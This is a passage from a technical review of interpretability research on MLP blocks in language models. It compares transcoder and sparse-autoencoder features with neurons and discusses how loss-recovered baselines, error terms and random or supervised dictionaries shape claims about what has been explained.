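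The next table gives results for some of the transcoders in the study. The two single-layer columns use a threshold of 0.6 and a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The two averages use a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, first half of model | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
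| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

On average, neuron features are active over ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size in the Gemma family. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to larger models having more neurons while the dictionaries stay at 262,144 features. That can only be part of the reason, because the number of neurons triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the share in this layer rises sixfold.

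The rise in the share of activations is less certain. It is clear in the single layer, but not in the averages over the second half of the model, which are 48%, 53%, 43% and 55%. On this stricter measure, neuron features account for more than half of late activations in 7 of the 13 transcoders.

Early layers match less well. In Gemma 3 4B, the share starts near zero and passes 50% around the middle of the model. The pattern is similar in circuits, where neuron features make up at most a third of the units in the first third of the layers and, for every transcoder tested except one, at least 40% in the last third. This may be because neurons in early layers are more polysemantic, so copying them helps a transcoder less.

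SAEs trained on the update also learn some features that match neurons, although they receive neither x nor h as input. The same team trained two on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with different random seeds, and compared their features with the neurons' output columns. With a looser threshold of 0.5, 4.4% of the features matched a neuron, and these accounted for 19% of activations. This is less than in transcoders, but some of the neuron basis remains visible in m after W_out has mixed the activations.

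### Agreement with the block's Jacobian

A feature that matches no neuron could still describe something real, such as a combination of several neurons. One way to check is to compare how the transcoder and the block respond to small changes in x. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features,

J_TC = Σ d eᵀ

where d is a feature's decoder column and e its encoder row. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B it was about 0.3. With neuron features alone it was still about 0.3, and with all the other features alone it was about 0.05.

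This measure does not automatically favour single neurons over combinations, even though the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose four neurons are active, with equal weights and perpendicular directions. A feature that copies one of them and a feature whose encoder and decoder average all four both have a similarity of 0.5 with the block's Jacobian. A combination scores lower only if some of its neurons are inactive on that token. The low figure is therefore evidence that most of the other features do not describe the block's local behaviour.

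This evidence is not conclusive. The test covers small changes around ordinary inputs, and the paper did not compare the block and the transcoder under larger interventions. A good description might also omit part of the Jacobian if that part is only interference between features in superposition, as Olah pointed out when he proposed training on Jacobians. Even the full transcoder reaches only 0.3, and keeping the same number of top neurons, with no training, did as well or better across the late layers.

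A case study of addition suggests that the partly aligned features matter. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same small subspace. Removing all 87 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 23.6% that remains without the 28 neurons. Of these features, 63 matched neurons closely on the decoder side, and removing only those left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call them artefacts of training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points, so they apparently carry some of the signal, even if the model can still add without them when the other features are intact.

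### Stability across random seeds

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder trained with a different random seed should learn it too. For TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features had a close match in the second run, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, just over 2%, and nearly half of these were neuron features. This layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations are counted separately, so the largest dictionary had about as many matched features as the layer has units.

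The other features also changed less during training than the neuron features did. In a TopK transcoder, their encoder rows had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while neuron features had almost no similarity to theirs. Many of the other features therefore still partly reflect their random initialisation.

These results depend heavily on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU and 262,000 features, about 67,000 features were stable across seeds but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features matched no single neuron. Most active features had also moved well away from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski list what these stable features are as an open question, which is important because the published Gemma transcoders they studied also use JumpReLU. Their conclusion that neuron features are possibly the only consistent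 structure holds much better for TopK than for JumpReLU.

A missing match does not prove that a feature is meaningful, either. The team trained an ordinary gated MLP to imitate a block that had the same form and number of neurons. It left 2.3% of the variance unexplained but reproduced only 73% of the neurons at a matching threshold of 0.7. With a quarter of the neurons, it reproduced 6%. An MLP can evidently imitate a block's outputs without reproducing all of its neurons, and some unmatched features may be imperfect copies of neurons.

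### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

To use neurons as a replacement for the block, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active ones on each token, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B this did badly on its own, with an FVU above 1. They then trained one linear map on the result,

m̂ = W_recon (Σ hᵢ wᵢ over the kept neurons) + b

using both the squared error on the update and the KL divergence of the model's predictions. After this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders with similar L0, but still a clearly higher FVU. Adding a linear map from the block's input reduced the FVU further without improving the KL divergence, and the order on KL was the same in the other models.

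The two measures can disagree because FVU measures error across all of m, while predictions depend on only some of it. Suppose 90% of the update's variance lies along directions that hardly affect the predictions and the other 10% along directions that do. A dictionary that reproduces 95% of the first part and 50% of the second has an FVU of 0.095. Pruned neurons that reproduce 40% of the first and 95% of the second have an FVU of 0.545, yet they preserve the predictions better. The paper concludes that some of the structure transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

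That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not fully support it. The linear map on the neurons was trained partly on KL divergence, and the paper reports no similar training for the transcoders, which normally train on squared error alone. Karvonen's short fine-tune of SAEs suggests this can matter a good deal, since much of its benefit came from a simple correction. Fitting the same linear map to a transcoder's output would make the comparison fair. An average over web text also gives little weight to structure that matters only in rare contexts.

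In circuits with 10 to 100 active units per token, the published Gemma transcoders did better than pruned neurons on another measure, the share of influence on the output that passes through the units rather than through reconstruction errors. The team's own TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

### Bigrams and moderate activations

Learned dictionaries clearly outperform neurons on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished each phrase from text with only one of the two words. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated each one. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons.

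The neurons do contain the information. A classifier using eight neurons from one layer detected the phrases almost perfectly, though no single neuron responded mainly to any one of them. This is expected under superposition for features that are individually rare. The lead appears in early layers, where few transcoder features match neurons.

How a dictionary is trained matters here as well. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% for a plain TopK one and 0.6% for neurons. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, reached 20.1% without a dictionary. Such models have far more neurons per layer, which may let each neuron be more specialised.

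On 113 classification tasks testing broader concepts, such as sentiment, programming languages and factual topics, the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B beat the best transcoder feature on 70 and lost on 18. But a unit can do well on such a test merely because it correlates with the concept. For example, a single neuron also did fairly well at detecting two-word phrases that it did not represent.

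Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar case in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, that paper found that neurons with a threshold applied can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. The later results show that this depends on how strongly the neurons are active.

In a coherence test on Gemma 3 4B, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons did worse than transcoder features only when weaker activations were included. One layer 22 neuron responds to "red" and "transparent" but also to words such as "display" and "visibility", and some transcoder features divide its activations into groups that make more sense.

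One transcoder variant learns a dictionary but keeps the neurons. Each neuron has 16 features, which can be active only when that neuron is among the most active. The variant's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was only 0.026 higher than an ordinary transcoder's. However, automated tests did not show that the resulting groups of features were easier to explain than groups from simpler clustering.

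The paper includes no systematic human evaluation. Its main results come from dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and from mostly English text. It also leaves weak activations largely unexplained.

### Neurons as parts of the update

Later layers still receive only m, so the basic premise of the implementation-detail argument holds, but these results weaken the inference that h can be ignored. With one linear correction, a few dozen neurons form a sparse description of the update that preserves the predictions well, even if it reconstructs m less accurately than a transcoder does. Someone who only wants to know what the block contributes may therefore still find the neurons useful. The neurons are also already part of the model and, unlike a dictionary's features, don't have to be learned separately.

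The matches also show that the neurons are less arbitrary than the phrase "implementation detail" suggests. A transcoder is trained only on x and m, so whatever it recovers about the neurons must be present in the function the block computes. The size of an activation can still be arbitrary, as the rescaled ReLU neuron showed, but rescaling doesn't change the neuron's input and output directions, which are what the features match.

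None of this requires every neuron to have a single meaning. A dictionary can still be worth training because it gives a more accurate reconstruction and can capture concepts that no single neuron represents. For example, a full list of neuron activations in an early layer would give the correct update, but it would not show a reader that the block had detected the phrase "social security".

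## How the target decides what counts as explained

Someone who claims to have explained 90% of an MLP block could mean 90% of the variance of the neuron activations, 90% of the variance of the residual-stream update, or 90% of the block's reduction in loss. Any of these can be true while the other two are false. For each target, the table lists what a full explanation would contain, what it would leave out and which test it has to pass.

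| Target | A full explanation would contain | It would leave out | Test it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations h | The features that make up every neuron's activation, including activity that W_out discards | How x produces the activations, and what later layers do with the result | Predict each neuron's activation on new text |
| Update m | Everything the block writes to the stream, split into features, and the texts in which it writes each one | The neurons, and the effect on later layers | Replace m in the model with far less damage than the average update would do |
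| Update m, predicted from x | The same, plus the input directions that activate each feature | The neurons, and the effect on later layers | Predict how m changes when x changes |
| Logit update | The tokens that the block directly promotes or suppresses | All indirect paths | Predict how removing a feature changes the logits while later blocks' outputs stay fixed |
| Residual stream r | All the information at that depth, from every block so far | Which block supplied it | Replace r with little damage to the predictions |
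| Predictions (end-to-end) | Whatever in the chosen vector affects the output | Anything without an effect, and the route by which the rest has one | Preserve the predictions, and respond as the original model does when someone deletes a later component |

The omissions in the third column are acceptable, but a test from one row cannot support a claim in another. For example, showing that a dictionary for r preserves the predictions does not show that it explains the MLP block just before r.

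### Loss recovered and its baseline

Take a model with a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 when a reconstruction replaces some component. If setting the component to zero gives a loss of 5.0, the loss recovered is

(5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 90%

If we instead set the component to its average over many texts and get a loss of 3.5, the same reconstruction scores

(3.5 − 3.2) / (3.5 − 3.0) = 60%

Scores against the zero and mean baselines differ because the component has a constant part. A dictionary with no features, whose decoder bias is the average vector, would give a loss of 3.5. It would score 75% against the zero baseline and 0% against the mean, so the mean is the fairer baseline for judging features. The score against the mean also depends on which texts are averaged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and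 Control*, average over sentences built for a single task. Substituting this average keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes only the information that distinguishes them.

Scores for an update and for the whole stream are not comparable, because their baselines differ. Zeroing an update leaves the embedding and every other block's output in place, while zeroing the stream removes everything the model has computed up to that point. If zeroing the update raises the loss by 0.4 and zeroing the stream raises it by 10, a reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.2 in both cases scores 50% for the update and 98% for the stream.

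A reconstruction of the residual stream can score highly while capturing nothing the block adds. In the Gemma-7B figures of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, deleting the block's update at layer 13 raises the loss by 0.045, while zeroing the stream raises it by 27.8. A reconstruction that was missing only this update would therefore recover about 99.8% of the loss.

### Stricter measures

Measuring recovered loss against a zero baseline can make an SAE's reconstruction look better than it is. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features for GPT-4's residual stream, recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure. But with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison because it expresses the damage in practical terms.

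The compute equivalent suits the residual stream better than a single block's update. If deleting a block hardly raises the loss, a dictionary that always outputs zero for that block's update would also have a high compute equivalent. Results for an update would therefore also need to include the compute equivalent of deleting the block.

Neither figure depends on whether anyone understands the features. An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct any vector perfectly with one active feature, by having a feature for every possible vector, but it would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether descriptions of the features were enough to reconstruct the activations. They used an automated method to describe each feature of an SAE for GPT-2 small as a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards. They then computed each feature's activation from its description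 alone, decoded the result and ran the rest of the model on it. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from only the previous token, but the reconstruction from descriptions lost most of what the SAE's own reconstruction had preserved.

Simulating features from their descriptions comes close to what people usually mean by "explained", because a vague description makes the simulation less accurate. For example, a description might say that a feature responds to "stop", when it responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". That description can do well on a test that mainly checks whether it covers the feature's active examples, but in the simulation it would switch the feature on in the wrong places. Token patterns are a crude way to describe features, though, so the result is a lower limit on how much of the dictionary people could describe.

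Two other measures examine the features one at a time. One trains a classifier on each feature for 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting a language or the phrase "social security", and records the best feature's loss on each task. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that we know which features a good dictionary should contain. The other asks how narrowly a feature affects the output. If δ lists the changes in all logits over the next 16 tokens after removing a feature, with the median change subtracted at each token, then

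(‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂)²

is the effective number of logits affected. It equals 1 if only one logit changes and 4 if four change equally. As a share of all logits, it was 10% to 14% for SAE features and about 60% for single coordinates of the stream.

These measures can rank SAEs differently. In GPT-2 small, allowing more active features per token made the features harder to describe with token patterns, but improved the classifiers and made the features' effects narrower, up to a point. The SAE with the best input descriptions may therefore not have the clearest effects.

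### The error term

For any target v, a dictionary gives

v = v̂ + e

where e is the error term, the part that no feature captures. The loss measures above discard e and record the damage. Methods for tracing circuits often keep it instead. They record e on each text and add it back as one extra unit, as Arora and colleagues did for the SAEs in their agreement circuits. The model then gives exactly its original output until someone changes a feature. Lowering a feature by Δ turns v into v − Δ d, where d is its decoder column, so any change in the output comes from the feature and not from the reconstruction error.

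Keeping the error term e makes even a useless dictionary look faithful. If the dictionary has no features, e contains the whole vector and the predictions match the original model's exactly. A circuit with error terms therefore needs a measure of how much they contribute.

One such measure is the necessity test of Makelov and colleagues, which removes the features and keeps the error. It replaces v with its average plus e and compares the model's performance with what remains when v is just the average. For example, let a logit difference be 3.3 normally, 0.8 with the average alone and 1.3 with the average plus the error. The necessity score is then

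1 − |1.3 − 0.8| / |3.3 − 0.8| = 0.8

A score of 1 would mean that the error had contained nothing useful for the task.

A transcoder's error term can also go out of date. Suppose the block writes 10 along some direction and the transcoder predicts 7, so the recorded error is 3. We then remove an earlier feature, after which the block writes 4 and the transcoder predicts 5. The true error is now −1, but a circuit that still adds the old error gives 8 instead of 4. The error term guarantees the right answer only on the original text without interventions, and we need interventions to test a circuit.

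### What the error contains

Gao and colleagues found that their data on dictionary size fitted best if the error levels off above zero, and they suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error directly, using published SAEs for the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from v to e explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear function of v predicted the squared length of e much better, usually explaining 80% to 95% of its variance outside the first and last few layers. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

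Missing features would produce an error of this kind. If the dictionary lacks a feature for a direction u at right angles to all its features, the error includes u (u · v), which is linear in v. Engels and colleagues found that, in middle layers, when dictionaries grew but the number of active features stayed fixed, the part of the error their map could predict shrank, while the rest stayed about the same size. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part, which suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer unlearned features.

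The SAE's error is e = v − v̂, where v is the activation vector and v̂ is the SAE's output. Since v is a linear function of itself, any part of e that a linear map from v cannot predict must come from v̂. This "nonlinear error" is the nonlinear part of the SAE's output with the sign reversed, so an SAE that always output the average vector would have none. The constant floor may therefore reflect how sparse encoders behave more than a separate kind of content in the model.

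Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. How harmful SAE errors are compared with other errors depends again on the baseline. Engels and colleagues cite Gurnee's finding that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. This difference disappeared in follow-up studies where the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. A likely reason is that the model is insensitive to most purely random directions.

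A small error in one space can be large in another, as the error weights for h, m and the logits showed. If the final stream has length 100 and the error has length 5, the error's squared length is 0.25% of the stream's. But if the error points along the difference between the unembedding rows for "is" and "are", and that difference has length one, the gap between the two logits changes by 5 (ignoring the final normalisation). Gao and colleagues found that at the last layers of GPT-2 small, the relative error in the stream fell while the damage to the predictions grew. They also found that the first token's vector was unusually easy to reconstruct, yet at the layers where that vector is very long, replacing it with its reconstruction did more harm than doing the same for other tokens. Later tokens use the first token's vector as a default place to direct their attention, so an error there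 can affect much more than the prediction at the first token.

### Supervised dictionaries as a control

An SAE's score is hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary would achieve. Makelov and colleagues built one by hand for a task that GPT-2 small can do. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses three attributes of such sentences: the name to be predicted, the repeated name and which of them comes first. For each value of each attribute, the supervised feature is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the overall average. A reconstruction is the overall average plus three features, one for each attribute.

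The main tests used the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads. Basic SAEs trained on sentences from the task preserved the relevant information well, but those trained on ordinary web text did not. The team then tried to change one attribute by removing one feature and adding another. Basic SAEs were much worse at this than the supervised dictionary. Gated and TopK SAEs did nearly as well as the dictionary, especially when the team chose the features that gave the best edit instead of those that best matched the attribute.

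Removing either the name to be predicted or the repeated name from one attention head's queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet at the best sparsity setting, SAEs had a reasonably matching feature for 81% to 85% of the names to be predicted and only 5% to 10% of the repeated names. The feature vectors for the repeated names are somewhat shorter. When the vectors for the names to be predicted were shrunk, the SAEs had matching features for more of the repeated names.

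None of these tests used h, m or the logit update, but the last result matters for an MLP block because W_out changes the lengths of features. Two concepts with lengths 3 and 2 in h might have lengths 1 and 4 in m, so an SAE could neglect a different concept at each site.

Makelov and colleagues also ran a small test on the last layer's residual stream in a model trained on children's stories. Editing the supervised features changed which animal the model favoured with 73% accuracy, compared with 77% for swapping the whole vector. Changing two to eight features of a TopK SAE did not achieve the full effect. The method should work for an MLP block if someone already knows which attributes the block uses, but nobody knows this for most blocks.

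### Random dictionaries as a control

The opposite control measures how well a dictionary can score with little learning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an SAE: one with the decoder fixed at random values, one with the encoder fixed at random values, and one in which each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. All the language-model tests were on the residual stream. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features on average.

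| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-feature classifier | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On an automated test of feature descriptions, the version with the restricted decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

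"Match" overstates the result, because across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for the classifiers and in 20 of 30 for editing. The editing score averages whether the chosen fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At the other two layers, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

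The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds. A column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction we choose. By comparison, among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given direction would have a similarity of only about 0.09. An autoencoder with this restricted decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the model's features. A random decoder is also a weak control for tests of input descriptions or classifiers, because these tests use only the activations, which the encoder is free to learn.

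The criticism of variance explained is better supported. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

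Makelov and colleagues had run a similar control, in which an SAE with a frozen random decoder was much worse at editing names. So a random baseline can fail badly if the test is specific enough. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or claim that their results carry over to them. A frozen random encoder would be an especially useful control for a transcoder, because the encoder describes how the block's input leads to its update.

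Tests that remove units need a different control, since removing almost any unit does some harm. Li and Subramani compared each task's circuit with random sets of the same size and with other tasks' circuits. For circuits of neurons, it mattered a lot which task's circuit was removed. For circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Showing that a task needs a particular MLP block is therefore very weak evidence about what the block does for that task.

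### Two imagined features

A judge who is told that a feature is active on dates in contracts might predict with 95% accuracy where it is active. Removing that feature might still leave the model's predictions unchanged.

If the feature comes from a dictionary for h, we should first multiply its decoder column by W_out. If the result is near zero, the feature belongs in an account of h but not in an account of m. Otherwise, the block writes something on these dates, and the feature belongs in an account of m even though the predictions don't change. Later layers may ignore this output, or may use it only in texts that the test did not include. Another component may also make up for the feature's loss, as backup attention heads do in the task that Makelov and colleagues studied. The feature does not belong in an account of the logit update or the predictions unless a better test finds an effect.

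Suppose nobody can describe a feature from its inputs and the judge does no better than chance, but removing the feature consistently lowers the logits of closing brackets by about 2. If the direct path alone produces this drop, we have explained one part of the logit update. Our account of m is still incomplete because it doesn't include the conditions under which the block writes this part. This gap is more serious for a transcoder, which is used to link the input to the update. The feature may still have a simple role that is not apparent from its examples, and a description based on its outputs could suggest better inputs to test.

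In an end-to-end dictionary, the effect on brackets would be weaker evidence, because training favours such effects and the feature may bypass a later block. Whatever the target, another useful control is to subtract random vectors of the same length on the same tokens. If they also lower the closing-bracket logits by 2, the feature has failed both tests.
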